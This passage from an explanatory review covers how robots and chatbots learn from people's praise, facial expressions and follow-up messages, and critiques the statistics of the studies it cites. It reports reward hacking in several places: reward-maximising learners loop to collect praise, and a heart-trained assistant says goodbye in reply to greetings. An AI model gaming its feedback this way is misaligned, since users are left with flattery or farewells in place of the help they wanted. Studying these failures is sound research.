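| Single steps | 39 | 24 different dogs took one step each | 36 people created at least one rewarding loop. A six-step loop through the garden earned +1.20 on average |
| Improving dog | 37 | One dog improved, then walked the six-step loop | The loop earned +0.67 |
| Longer training | 41 | The dog did the task perfectly for seven game days, then walked the loop | The loop earned +0.19, not clearly different from zero |
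| Real learning | 180 | Dogs learned from the feedback, using six different algorithms | Participants taught the whole task more successfully to dogs that treated feedback as a signal |

In the last experiment, participants taught all the dogs to stay on the path. But dogs that maximised reward often walked back and forth along it, collecting praise without entering the house. Participants did not reduce their praise for these dogs any more than for the others. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task less well. Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment with 180 people teaching dogs that never explored at random, and with another 180 teaching a virtual child. In both cases, learners again did better if they treated feedback as a signal.

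This is strong evidence that people's praise is unsuitable as a quantity to maximise, but weaker evidence about what people intend. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake, so some participants may have been trying to provide incentives and failing. Ten short game days may not have been enough for them to find out what was going wrong. The researchers' stronger argument is that participants kept rewarding the intermediate steps even as they watched the dogs exploit the praise.

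Some people's feedback also seemed to be about more than individual actions. In the first experiment, the feedback of 16 people fitted a pattern of rewarding a dog for stepping onto any path tile, even if it was walking away from the house. They may have been teaching it to stay on the path first. A learner that took every "good" to mean "this is the correct next step" would sometimes misunderstand them.

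The communication view suggests that a robot should treat feedback as evidence of what a person wants. Suppose the robot starts by thinking that Ana is equally likely to want it to joke, help or stay quiet. It assumes that she praises the right action 80% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. If it helps and she says "good", the probability that she wants help rises from 0.33 to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2) = 0.67. A second "good" raises it to 0.89 and a third to 0.97. After that, more praise adds almost no information, so the robot has little reason to repeat an action just to be praised again.

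*Social is special*, an earlier theoretical paper by Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), points out that such a learner can also draw conclusions about actions it hasn't taken. A mother scolds a toddler for climbing onto a chair, from which he could reach the kitchen counter and a butcher's knife. If he asks himself why she objected, he may realise that climbing onto the counter and playing with the knife are wrong too. TAMER would learn only that climbing onto the chair brings criticism, unless its model happens to generalise.

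Sarin, Ho and colleagues found in *Punishment* that people expected a punishment that carried a message but caused the recipient no loss to work as well as one that caused a loss. None of these experiments involved a robot, but Thomaz's players similarly used rewards as hints and encouragement.

### Reactions that are not messages

The communication argument applies to feedback that people give on purpose, so a laugh that Ana can't hold back isn't advice to the robot. Ho and colleagues make this exception in *Social is special*. Their example is people who can't help laughing when someone passes gas. Such laughter is rarely meant as approval, and they argue that a learner should not interpret it as a message about what to do.

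An involuntary reaction can still show how an event affected someone. That makes it more like an ordinary outcome, so there is a better case for adding such reactions up over time. TAMER's focus on immediate reactions then becomes a weakness, because Ana can consider the long term when she decides what to say but not when she laughs. TAMER would therefore choose the joke that makes her lose her place in the bills, while a robot that planned ahead would help her with them.

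Reactions can also fade for different reasons. Ana may stop praising the robot for staying quiet because she now expects it, even though she still wants quiet. If she stops laughing at a joke she has heard ten times, she probably finds it less funny, and the robot should lower its estimate of how much she enjoys it.

To apply this distinction, a robot would have to recognise which reactions Ana intends as feedback. Ho and colleagues review evidence that children and adults learn differently from someone who makes eye contact or says their name before demonstrating something. A robot could look for the same cues. If Ana says "good" while looking at the robot, she probably intends it as feedback, unlike a laugh at the newspaper. A smile at the robot would still be ambiguous.

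*Face Valuing* (Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton, 2016) offers a way to use involuntary expressions without deciding in advance what they mean. The agent had to choose the right grip for an object. It received explicit feedback from the user and used the user's facial features to predict the discounted total of the explicit reward still to come. If the user often frowns shortly before pressing a button to complain, the agent learns to expect a low return when it detects a frown. It can then change its grip before the user presses the button. In preliminary tests, the agent adapted quickly to changes in what the user wanted, with little explicit feedback.

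This differs from Broekens's sum because the expression isn't a reward. The agent gains nothing by making someone smile unless smiles tend to come before approval. But it maximises a long-run total of human reward, so generous praise could still lead it into a loop.

Candon's more recent system combines button presses with the actions people take during a shared task. These actions are easier than a smile to match to something specific the robot did. If someone puts an object aside, the mistake was handing them that object.

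People can also start using an involuntary signal on purpose, as some museum visitors in Li and colleagues' study may have done when told that their expressions counted. If Ana learns that the robot watches her face, she may start smiling to say "good". A robot that still treated each smile as simple enjoyment would then have a reason to keep her smiling instead of finishing the job.

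## What social robots have learned from people's reactions

When researchers reward a physical robot for people's reactions, the robot's policy can change, the signal that earns the reward can rise, and the person can gain something the reward didn't measure. In Ana's kitchen, the robot might tell more jokes, Ana might smile more, and she might finish her bills sooner. Any of these can happen without the others. A decoder that produced pure noise would still change the policy, because the robot adjusts its values to whatever number it receives.

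In an early trial, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2008) had a robot learn from people's signs of discomfort. *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) cites the trial as an example of *policy gradient* learning, which adjusts continuous settings instead of choosing from a list of actions. The robot adjusted its distance from people, its eye contact, and the speed and timing of its movements. For example, a robot standing 90 cm away could try 80 cm and 100 cm, then move towards whichever distance caused less discomfort.

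### How Tega's reward worked

In *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children's Second Language Skills* (2016), Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues put the furry robot Tega in three preschool classrooms near Boston. Children aged three to five played a tablet game in which an animated toucan taught them Spanish words, and Tega joined in as a teammate. Its hints followed a script, but it could also respond emotionally after each task, and it learned which response to choose.

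Tega had seven actions: six emotional responses, such as an excited "Woo hoo, you're trying so hard!" or a yawn, and doing nothing. It distinguished 24 states, according to the child's valence (three levels) and engagement (two levels), whether the child had just used the tablet, and whether the last answer was right. A smartphone next to the robot ran Affdex, a commercial program that estimated valence from −100 to 100 and engagement from 0 to 100 from the child's face. The reward was

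reward = 0.4 × (valence + 100) / 2 + 0.6 × engagement

The first part converts valence to a scale from 0 to 100. A child with a valence of 20 and an engagement of 50 gives a reward of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54.

Tega learned with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning. Where Q-learning uses the value of the best action in the next state, SARSA uses the value of the action the robot actually takes there:

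new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the next action − old value)

Gordon and colleagues give the learning rates but not the discount factor, so this example assumes that γ is 0.9. It also assumes that Tega's estimated value is 500 for an excited response and 520 for its next action. In the first session the learning rate α was 0.5, so a reward of 54 would raise the first value to 500 + 0.5 × (54 + 0.9 × 520 − 500) = 511. From the fifth session α was 0.1, and the same experience would raise it only to 502.2.

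Each raw point of engagement adds 0.6 to the reward, and each raw point of valence adds 0.2. However, Tega's gestures had little effect on engagement. Gordon and colleagues compared the ten seconds before each gesture with the ten seconds after it. The only significant change in engagement was a drop after a long yawn. Valence rose after the yawn, a nod, an interested lean and a cheerful sound, and dropped sharply after a sad gesture.

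This made it harder for Tega to learn from the reward. If a nod raised a child's valence by 10 points, the reward rose by 2. But if a noise in the classroom lowered the child's engagement by 4 points at the same time, the reward also fell by 2.4, and the nod appeared to be a mistake. Tega would need many nods to average out such accidents, but each session lasted only a few minutes.

### What happened to the children

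Thirty-four children took part over two months. The researchers excluded seven who completed fewer than three sessions from the analysis, and another nine who were not native English speakers and did not follow the spoken directions. That left 18 children, nine with a Tega that learned and nine with a Tega that kept its starting policy. The starting policy mirrored the child's apparent mood, but tended to respond negatively when the child was wrong or not paying attention to the game.

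The learning robot's policy moved further from the starting policy over the sessions and had not converged after seven. The nine children's policies also ended up very different, which Gordon and colleagues interpret as personalisation. But Tega chose its responses at random 75% of the time in the first session and 25% from the third session on, and random choices and a noisy reward would also have made the policies differ. A better test of personalisation would be whether children responded more positively to their own policy than to another child's.

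From the first session to the last, valence rose by 7 points with the learning robot and fell by 18 with the fixed one (p = 0.025). Each average has a standard error of 6, so the rise could easily be chance, and the fall is clearer. The researchers decided to compare valence after finding that gestures barely affected engagement. They did not report how the groups compared on engagement, although engagement had the larger weight in the reward.

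The children may also have become bored with the fixed robot, or discouraged by its gloomy reactions to their mistakes. A third group with a robot that responded at random would have helped separate the effect of the robot's learning from the effect of variety in its responses. The children learned some of the Spanish words, especially those the game repeated most, but Gordon and colleagues did not report whether one group learned more than the other.

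### How large an effect a small trial can detect

A trial's *power* is the probability that it will find a statistically significant difference if there really is one. Researchers usually aim for 80%. With two equal groups, the smallest average difference that a trial can detect with that power is roughly

d = 2.8 × √(2 / n)

n is the number of people in each group, and d is in standard deviations, which measure how much individuals differ. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. For nine children per group, the formula gives 1.3, and a more exact calculation for small groups gives 1.4. With a difference that large, the average child in one group would score higher than about 92% of the other group.

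The observed effect was almost exactly that size. A standard error of 6 with nine children implies a standard deviation of 18, so the 25-point gap is 1.4 standard deviations. Few changes to a tutor's gestures are likely to have such a large effect. If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in six. When it did, it would overestimate the effect, because the difference between the groups has to reach about one standard deviation to be significant. The Tega result is a reason to run a larger trial, but a poor guide to how much a learning robot improves children's mood.

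Studies need much larger groups to detect smaller differences. Reliably detecting a difference of 1.2 standard deviations takes 12 people per group, while 0.9 takes 21 and 0.5 takes 64. Scheunemann's first study of a self-motivated robot had only 16 people, which helps explain why it found medium-sized effects but no statistically significant ones.

Researchers can get more statistical power from the same number of people by having everyone meet both robots, since they can then compare each person's reactions to the two. But meeting the first robot can influence how people react to the second.

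### Jokes, puzzles and repetition

Weber and colleagues ran into this problem with Reeti, a robot with an expressive face. It told jokes to 24 students, who each had one session with a learning version and one with a version that chose its actions at random. Half started with the learning version. In each session the robot performed 25 actions, which included three types of joke, funny faces, silly sounds and combinations of these. A webcam detected smiles and a headset microphone detected laughter. The reward was the average of the smile and laughter scores, measured from the punchline to the end of the action.

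The current smile and laughter scores also described the state. Because these scores are continuous, the robot couldn't keep a separate value for every state as Tega did. Instead, it calculated each action's value as a weighted sum of the two scores and learned the weights.

The learning robot came to favour certain kinds of action, while the random one hardly did. But over both sessions, the two versions amused the students about equally. (The paper gives p = .022 for this comparison, but its mean and standard error give about .22 in a one-sided test or .44 in a two-sided one.) Students who met the learning robot first were more amused in both sessions than those who met the random robot first.

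Weber and colleagues concluded that the first robot had made a lasting impression, so they compared the first sessions alone, with 12 people in each group. The learning robot did better by 0.87 standard deviations (p = .02). That p value also fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test gives about .045, which is barely significant, and the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data.

A simpler explanation for the same pattern is that the 12 students who started with the learning robot may have laughed more easily, which would have made them more amused in both sessions whatever the robot did. The two groups had rated their own sense of humour about equally, but they could still have differed in how readily they laughed. The trial shows that a robot can develop preferences from smiles and laughter, but it is weak evidence that doing so makes people laugh more.

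When asked which version they preferred, 54% of the students chose the second one they met, 25% chose the first, and the rest couldn't say. Some ratings were higher for the random robot, which the researchers attribute to its greater variety.

Variety mattered more clearly in a trial with Pepper, the humanoid robot from the handshake experiments. In *When robot personalisation does not help* (Gao, Barendregt and colleagues, 2018), Pepper helped 24 university students and researchers with nonograms, which are logic puzzles on a grid. When someone seemed stuck, Pepper could explain the rules, offer to fill in a square, say that the puzzle was hard, or reassure the person. It learned which of these four kinds of support to give in one group of 12, and chose at random in the other.

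The reward combined progress on the puzzle with verbal thanks. The researchers had told participants to say "thank you" if they liked a remark and to ignore it if they didn't, so the thanks were explicit feedback. The learning method, Exp3, is a *bandit* algorithm, which chooses repeatedly from a fixed set of options and doesn't plan ahead. It gives each option a weight, which increases after a reward, and increases more for options it rarely chooses. If all four kinds of support start with a 25% chance and the exploration setting is 0.2, a reward of 1 for reassurance raises its chance to 28%. As rewards accumulate, the robot increasingly repeats one kind of support.

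People in both groups became faster at nonograms by a similar amount, but participants solved the puzzles more efficiently with the random robot and preferred it. This is probably because the best support depends on what the robot has already said. Someone may be grateful for an explanation of the rules during the first puzzle and irritated by it during the third. Exp3 looks for a single best option, so it couldn't learn that Pepper should explain once and then try something else. Gao and colleagues' program suppressed some remarks that were clearly out of place, but this didn't make the learning robot the better tutor.

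### Teaching Haru

Researchers have trained Haru, an experimental tabletop robot with screens for eyes, using both people's facial expressions and their explicit feedback. In *Affective Behavior Learning for Social Robot Haru with Implicit Evaluative Feedback*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2022) used implicit reactions to shape how Haru expressed emotion. In *Shaping Haru's Affective Behavior with Valence and Arousal Based Implicit Facial Feedback*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022) measured valence (how positive or negative someone's expression is) and arousal (how calm or excited they appear) from the face.

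A robot needs many attempts to learn from one person's facial expressions. *Shaping Affective Robot Haru's Reactive Response* describes how people who know the system first train Haru in simulation, choosing the simulated reactions and rewards themselves. New users then only have to personalise a robot that already behaves sensibly.

A later study, *Autonomous Storytelling for Social Robot with Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, returned to explicit feedback. Twenty students acted happy, sad, neutral and surprised, and taught Haru how they would like it to tell stories in each mood. Haru could vary its speed, its pitch, the type of story and whether it smiled, giving 24 combinations. The student approved (+1) or disapproved (−1) each time, for at most 100 rounds.

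Haru had 96 pairs to try, each matching one of four moods with one of 24 combinations. All the values started at zero, and Haru always chose the combination with the highest value. Once a student approved of a combination, Haru tended to repeat it until the student disapproved. This method quickly finds a style that someone accepts, though not necessarily the one they would like best. The students gave more disapproval than approval in the first quarter of training and almost only approval in the last quarter.

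The students rated the trained Haru's storytelling 1.31 points higher on a five-point scale than a neutral Haru's, and not significantly lower than a human storyteller's. But the neutral Haru could learn only which type of story to tell, and it always spoke at the same speed and pitch. The students may have preferred the trained Haru simply because it was more expressive, or because they had spent longer training it. Zhang and colleagues could have separated these effects by having each student also rate a Haru that somebody else had trained.

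A robot's expressiveness can make a large difference to engagement even when the robot doesn't learn it from reward. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) reports a trial in which a robot signalled attention while people talked, using behaviour specified by its designers. The median engagement score, measured from participants' faces, was 44, compared with 17 for a robot without these signals. A learning robot should therefore be judged by whether it outperforms a well-designed robot with fixed behaviour, not just an unexpressive one.

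People may also give an appealing robot approval it hasn't earned. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) presents a pilot study of whether people give cute robots more praise for poor performance. If they do, the praise could trap a robot in the kind of loop that kept Ana's tea from arriving. The effect would matter for Tega and Haru, whose makers designed them to be endearing.

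### Museum visitors and shoppers

Visitors to a public place can walk away from a robot, so how long they stay is a useful measure of their interest. Lindsey, a robot guide at a museum in Lincoln, England, gave more than 2,300 tours in 103 days of an early deployment, but visitors completed only about 18% of them. Del Duchetto and Hanheide (2022), in *Learning on the Job*, let the robot learn how to hold visitors' attention. It could now choose the order of the exhibits and decide whether to give extra information, which it had previously left to the visitor.

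A network estimated visitors' engagement from the robot's camera about once a second. The program averaged the estimates over each action, classed the result as low, medium or high, and drew a random reward from the matching third of the range from 0 to 1. To make the robot try new things, the learning algorithm, UCBVI, added a bonus to the value of actions the robot had rarely tried in a given state. The bonus shrank as the robot gained experience.

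Every reward was positive, so the robot could collect more reward by making the tour longer. Six actions with medium engagement give a total of about 3 (6 × 0.5), while three with high engagement give about 2.5 (3 × 0.83). Del Duchetto and Hanheide acknowledge that their reward favours longer tours.

The robot learned for eight weeks from December 2021 and then went back to its old policy for two weeks as a check.

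| Measure | While the robot was learning | After it went back to the old policy |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibits visited per tour | Up 22.8% | Back to about the earlier level |
| Tours completed | Up about 30% | Back to about the earlier level |
| Engagement detected by the camera | Down | Higher again |

The return to earlier levels is good evidence that the new policy lengthened the tours, though different people visited in different weeks. The fall in engagement is harder to explain. Del Duchetto and Hanheide suggest that face masks may have confused the camera, but masks would explain the whole pattern only if fewer visitors wore them in the last two weeks. The new policy may also have kept less interested visitors who would otherwise have left, which would lower average engagement even if nobody became more bored.

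Visitors were free to leave, so longer tours suggest that they found the tour worth continuing. Nobody tested whether they enjoyed it more or remembered more about the exhibits.

One trial shows how strongly the choice of reward can affect what a robot learns. In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) put Sota, a 28 cm humanoid robot, in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days to give directions and chat. Sota could speak at three speeds and give either concise or detailed answers, for six combinations in total. The researchers ran the same learning method with three rewards, each for about 480 conversations.

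The method was Thompson sampling, another bandit algorithm. For each speaking style, the program keeps a range of plausible success rates. Before a conversation, it draws one rate at random from each range and uses the style with the highest draw. A style that has succeeded in three out of five conversations has a wide range, so it will sometimes be chosen over a style with a better record. After a hundred conversations the range is much narrower, and a poor style is rarely chosen.

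| What counted as success | Style the robot used most | Style with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The user gave a rating of 6 or 7 out of 7 | Normal speed, detailed (50.0%) | Normal speed, concise (63.3%) |
| The conversation ended with thanks or a goodbye | Normal speed, concise (30.8%) | Normal speed, concise (39.2%) |
| The conversation had at least two exchanges | Slow, concise (42.4%) | Fast, detailed (59.8%) |

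The contrast was clearest for fast, detailed answers, which kept the conversation going in 70 of 117 attempts but led to a proper goodbye in none of eight. Song and colleagues suggest that detailed answers prolong a conversation and prevent a clean ending. That can't be the whole explanation, because detailed answers at normal speed led to a goodbye 36.2% of the time, nearly as often as concise ones.

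Most of the other differences between the best styles are small. For keeping a conversation going, the slow and concise style succeeded 59.6% of the time, almost the same as the fast and detailed one. Each reward had only one run, so a second run might have favoured a different style. Three of the researchers watched the conversations live and voted on whether they met the second and third criteria, so the robot did not have to detect these outcomes itself.

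The trial could not show whether learning improved the conversations. The researchers also ran a version that chose styles evenly, but mostly on holidays, when the mall had different visitors, so they considered a comparison unfair.

### Did people gain anything the reward did not measure?

Vocabulary is clearer evidence than smiles or time spent, because a test can measure it without the robot's sensors. Park, Grover and colleagues (2019) used Tega again in *A Model-free Affective Reinforcement Learning Approach to Personalization* and gave children a vocabulary test. The table compares this trial with the others.

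| Trial | Did the policy change? | Did the rewarded signal improve against a comparison? | Did people gain anything else? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tega, Spanish words | Yes | Valence did. No comparison for engagement | No comparison of word learning |
| Reeti, jokes | Yes | Not over both sessions | No consistent preference for the learning robot |
| Pepper, puzzles | Yes | No, people did better with random support | No, they preferred the random robot |
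| Haru, stories | Yes | Approval rose, without a fair comparison | Higher ratings, but the other robot was less expressive |
| Lindsey, museum tours | Yes | No, detected engagement fell | Longer tours, which the reward also favoured |
| Sota, shopping mall | Yes | No fair comparison | Not measured |
| Tega, early literacy | Yes | Not compared directly | Yes, more words learned |

The literacy trial involved 67 children aged four to six who were learning English or growing up bilingual. Tega told each child a story once a week for six to eight weeks, asked questions about it, and invited the child to retell it. For 22 children, the robot learned which of 81 books to choose. Another 22 had a robot with a fixed curriculum, though two of them moved away during the trial. The remaining 23 had no robot and only took the tests.

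Every child with a robot heard the same four target stories, which contained 25 unfamiliar words such as "donned" and "clamor". The personalised robot chose an easier or harder version of each story, while the fixed one followed a set sequence. In the test, children had to pick the right picture out of four for each word.

| Group | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 79% | 75% |
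| Fixed curriculum | 75% | 61% |
| Personalised | 74% | 51% |

The personalised group's error rate was 10 percentage points lower than the fixed group's, a difference of about two and a half words out of 25 (p = .028, d = 0.69). This is the best evidence in any of these trials that rewarding a robot partly for people's reactions can benefit those people. Children in the personalised group also leaned forward more and had higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, though neither measure was part of the reward. With groups of about 20, a trial can reliably detect only differences of 0.9 standard deviations or more, so the true benefit may be smaller than measured.

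It is less clear that the children's facial expressions contributed much. The reward was half engagement and half learning. The engagement score was 25n if the child answered a question and 25(n − 5) if not, where n ranged from 1 to 4 according to how expressive the child's face was. The learning score ranged from −100, if the child repeated nothing relevant when retelling the story, to 100, for a phrase with a new word and grammar at or above the child's level.

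If a child with n = 3 answers a question and later uses such a phrase, the reward is 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 100 = 87.5. If the same child has the same expression but doesn't answer and repeats nothing, the reward is 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × (−100) = −75. The total reward can vary by 200 points. The learning score accounts for 100, answering for 62.5 and facial expression for only 37.5. The robot was therefore rewarded mainly for what children said, and half of its reward measured the language skills the researchers hoped to improve.

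The learned policies were also unfinished. On average, the robot tried each of the 120 combinations of state and action fewer than four times per child. Two children's policies had the same best action in only 21% of cases, which Park and colleagues regard as strong evidence of personalisation. But choosing at random among the six possible actions would produce agreement about 17% of the time.

The robot could have helped the children even if its policy was unreliable. After every retelling, it updated a list of the words each child knew and an estimate of the child's grammar, and used both to work out how hard each book would be for that child. The fixed robot did not adjust its stories this way. Tracking what a child already knows is a well-established way to improve teaching, and it doesn't require a camera. To find out what the facial data added, the researchers would need another group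 whose robot kept the same records but received only the learning half of the reward.

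## Learning from users' reactions in conversation

Tega met one child at a time, for a few minutes, and needed software to decode the child's facial expressions before it could learn anything. A chatbot can exchange messages with many people at once, and each user's reaction is recorded in their next message. If someone types "shorter, please", the system can detect the complaint without a camera, and it is usually clear which reply the user meant. Researchers have therefore used text chat to test learning from reactions on far more data than any robot has collected. None of the experiments in this section involved a robot.

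In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how common these reactions are. They had a language model sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. About 26.5% of the messages refined or corrected an earlier request, and only 1.25% expressed praise. Thomaz's players gave their simulated cook mostly praise, probably because they were trying to teach it, whereas chatbot users want an answer and have little reason to write again once they have it.

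### Finding rewards in stored chats

Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) tried training dialogue models on users' reactions in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*. They put more than 40 small models online and stored 46,061 exchanges, each with a user's message and a bot's reply. Users could also vote replies up or down.

In the project's first paper, *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues argued that asking people to press buttons "does not scale" and proposed using implicit signals, such as the sentiment of users' messages and the length of the conversation. For the 2020 paper, the team computed about 30 candidate rewards and checked which were higher for upvoted replies than for downvoted ones. Eight were, but conversation length was not among them.

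Only two of the eight rewards measured how the user reacted. One was the sentiment of the user's message, estimated by a program trained to predict the emojis in tweets, and the other was laughter, detected by counting strings such as "ha" and "lol". Two more measured how similar the bot's reply was to the user's message, and the remaining four depended only on the bot's own words, such as whether it asked questions or repeated itself. In the combined reward, sentiment and laughter had a weight of 0.1 each, so four fifths of the weight went to rewards that did not depend on the user's reaction.

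The bots learned *offline*, from the stored exchanges alone. This let the researchers filter out profanities and test each bot before anyone talked to it. They had seen Microsoft delete its 2016 chatbot within a day because it had picked up offensive language from users.

Q-learning tends to overestimate the value of actions when it learns offline, because it updates its estimates using the highest estimated value in the next state. Here an action is the choice of the next word from a vocabulary of 20,000, and most words never occur in a given position in the data. Suppose ten such words are all worth 0, but their estimates are typically wrong by about 1 in either direction. The highest estimate will be around 1.5, and Q-learning will use it. A bot learning in live conversation would try the word, get no reward and lower the estimate, but an offline bot can't test it. One of the team's bots,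 trained this way, said "where did you say to me?"

Jaques and colleagues used two remedies. The program calculated each estimate of future reward five times, with random parts of the network switched off, and took the lowest result. It also penalised the bot for drifting from the language model it had started as.

### The penalty for drift

The original model had learned from film dialogue and Reddit conversations, so it already gave nonsense a low probability. The penalty makes use of this:

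score = average reward / c − drift

drift = sum over all replies of: new probability × ln(new probability / original probability)

The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the influence reward for simulated agents. The constant c sets how much the reward counts, and Jaques and colleagues set it to 2. Their program applied the penalty word by word, but whole replies make a simpler example. Suppose Ana types that she is doing her bills, and the bot has three possible replies, with rewards invented for this example.

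| Reply | Original probability | Reward | Probability with the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Good luck with them." | 80% | 0 | 59% |
| "You're doing brilliantly!" | 19.9% | 2 | 40% |
| "so good so good so good" | 0.1% | 4 | 0.5% |

Without the penalty, the bot would always choose the third reply. With the penalty, always choosing it scores 4/2 − ln(1/0.001) = 2 − 6.91 = −4.91. The original model, which has no drift, scores 0.20. The best possible policy multiplies each original probability by e^(reward/c) and rescales them to add up to 1. It scores 0.41 − 0.11 = 0.30.

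The penalty therefore keeps the bot from talking nonsense, which the original model would almost never produce. It does less to prevent the second reply, which is normal English and becomes twice as likely whether or not Ana is doing brilliantly.

### People preferred the untrained bot

Jaques and colleagues tested the bots on 80 online workers, who chatted with each bot for at least six turns and rated it on five seven-point scales. The table gives averages with 95% confidence intervals. The last column combines users' sentiment and laughter, and higher numbers mean more positive reactions.

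| Bot | Quality | Total of five scales | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 2.65 ± 0.46 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | −0.04 |
| Drift penalty, Q-learning | 2.23 ± 0.44 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 0.10 |
| Drift penalty, softer variant | 1.98 ± 0.44 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 0.25 |
| Earlier offline method | 1.80 ± 0.41 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | −0.20 |
| Plain offline Q-learning | 1.30 ± 0.19 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 0.01 |

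The drift penalty clearly improved offline learning. The bots that used it also drew more positive sentiment and laughter than the original model, but people rated them lower. The difference in quality ratings could be chance, since the intervals overlap, but the difference in total ratings is too large to be chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger language model, the original was again rated higher for quality, at 3.11 against 2.38 for the best trained bot.

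One reason is that the trained bots repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that, with so little data, the bots kept to the narrow range of conversations that had earned a high reward. A user can laugh at a cheerful remark and still find the whole conversation tedious.

The paper also claims that implicit signals worked better than votes. A bot trained only on users' sentiment scored 2.60 for quality and one trained only on votes scored 2.53, but each score has an interval of about half a point either way. The bot trained on votes had a slightly higher total across the five scales, 14.53 to 14.40. The repeat experiment supports the claim more strongly, with quality scores of 2.47 for sentiment and 2.14 for votes, and totals of 15.40 and 13.00. However, sentiment was the best of the eight rewards compared there, and picking out the winner tends to exaggerate its lead.

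The researchers' explanation is that users voted too rarely to provide a good training signal. This is plausible and matches what happened with button presses for robots. But the votes were still essential, because the team used them to decide which of the 30 signals to trust.

### Training on what users type next

Besides scoring the sentiment of a complaint, the large language models behind today's chatbots can usually work out what was wrong and write a better answer. Several recent methods use this ability to create training data.

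Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, had a model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up, then trained the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. Its win rate against ChatGPT's original answers, as judged by a second language model, rose from 32.5% to 52.0%. Ten people also compared answers and preferred the trained model's 72.6% of the time.

Much of this gain did not come from the users' feedback. The model still reached 46.3% when the researchers trained it on new answers it had written without seeing the users' follow-ups. Filtering out poor rewrites and prompts raised the gain on the same kind of test from 2.5 points to 23.4. The filter relied on existing reward models, so users' complaints helped mainly when another model rated the resulting answer as better.

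Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to do without rewrites. Their program takes the answer the model gave and calculates the probability of each word twice, once as before and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt:

advantage of a word = ln(probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the complaint lowers the probability of the first extra word from 0.6 to 0.03. Its advantage is ln(0.03/0.6) ≈ −3.0, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of "yes" rises from 0.90 to 0.95, its advantage is about 0.05, so training hardly changes it. This assigns credit precisely, separating the part of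 the answer the user disliked from the part that was fine. If the user's next message is about something else, the advantages are close to zero and the model learns little from it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, containing about 50,000 follow-ups. The conversations came from a collection that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. The table shows results for two of the models, and for one of those two when trained instead on a random, unfiltered sample of the same size.

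| Model and data | General chat | Following instructions | Hard maths and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, filtered | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, filtered | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |

The gains are mostly small, but the method needed no ratings. The small losses in maths and coding occurred with the smaller model and the unfiltered data, which suggests that the method depends on data that contains complaints and a model that interprets them well.

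Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are more sceptical. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that feedback made up more than half of users' later messages, but a language model asked to find this feedback detected only 36% of it. Praise was also a poor guide to quality. In one of their two collections, many users who praised the chatbot were encouraging it to carry out harmful requests.

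They then had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had criticised, and trained two older models on the rewrites. The table shows results for one of these, Vicuna-7B, trained on rewrites of WildChat conversations. The short questions come from a set of 80 that people wrote for testing, and the complex ones come from real users.

| Training data | Short questions | Complex requests |
|---|---|---|
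| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| New answers to random messages | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to messages that led to criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the criticism produced the best score on short questions and the worst on complex ones, where it scored below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state clearly what they want in complex requests, so a model that has learned to infer unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. Their results don't contradict Kleine Buening's, because the methods and models differ. Both studies tested whether models give better answers to standard questions, but neither measured whether the people who had complained were happier afterwards.

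### Hearts from a million conversations

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on real users. People who chat with Meta's assistant can hold down a message and mark it with a heart. This is explicit feedback because users give it on purpose, though the researchers call it implicit. Hearts are rare, at about one per thousand messages.

The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would receive a heart. They then trained the assistant on a weighted mix of this prediction and two other rewards, for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to different versions of the assistant, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

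| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The trial was large and randomised, so it is strong evidence that a reward learned from past reactions can change how often new users react. The gains were greatest in role play, relationship support and companionship, which are close to what many social robots are for.

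The training also had clear drawbacks. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant therefore learned to say goodbye, sometimes in reply to a greeting, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. This reward hacking happened even though the training included a penalty for drift. The penalty did little to prevent it because a farewell is as ordinary as "You're doing brilliantly!"

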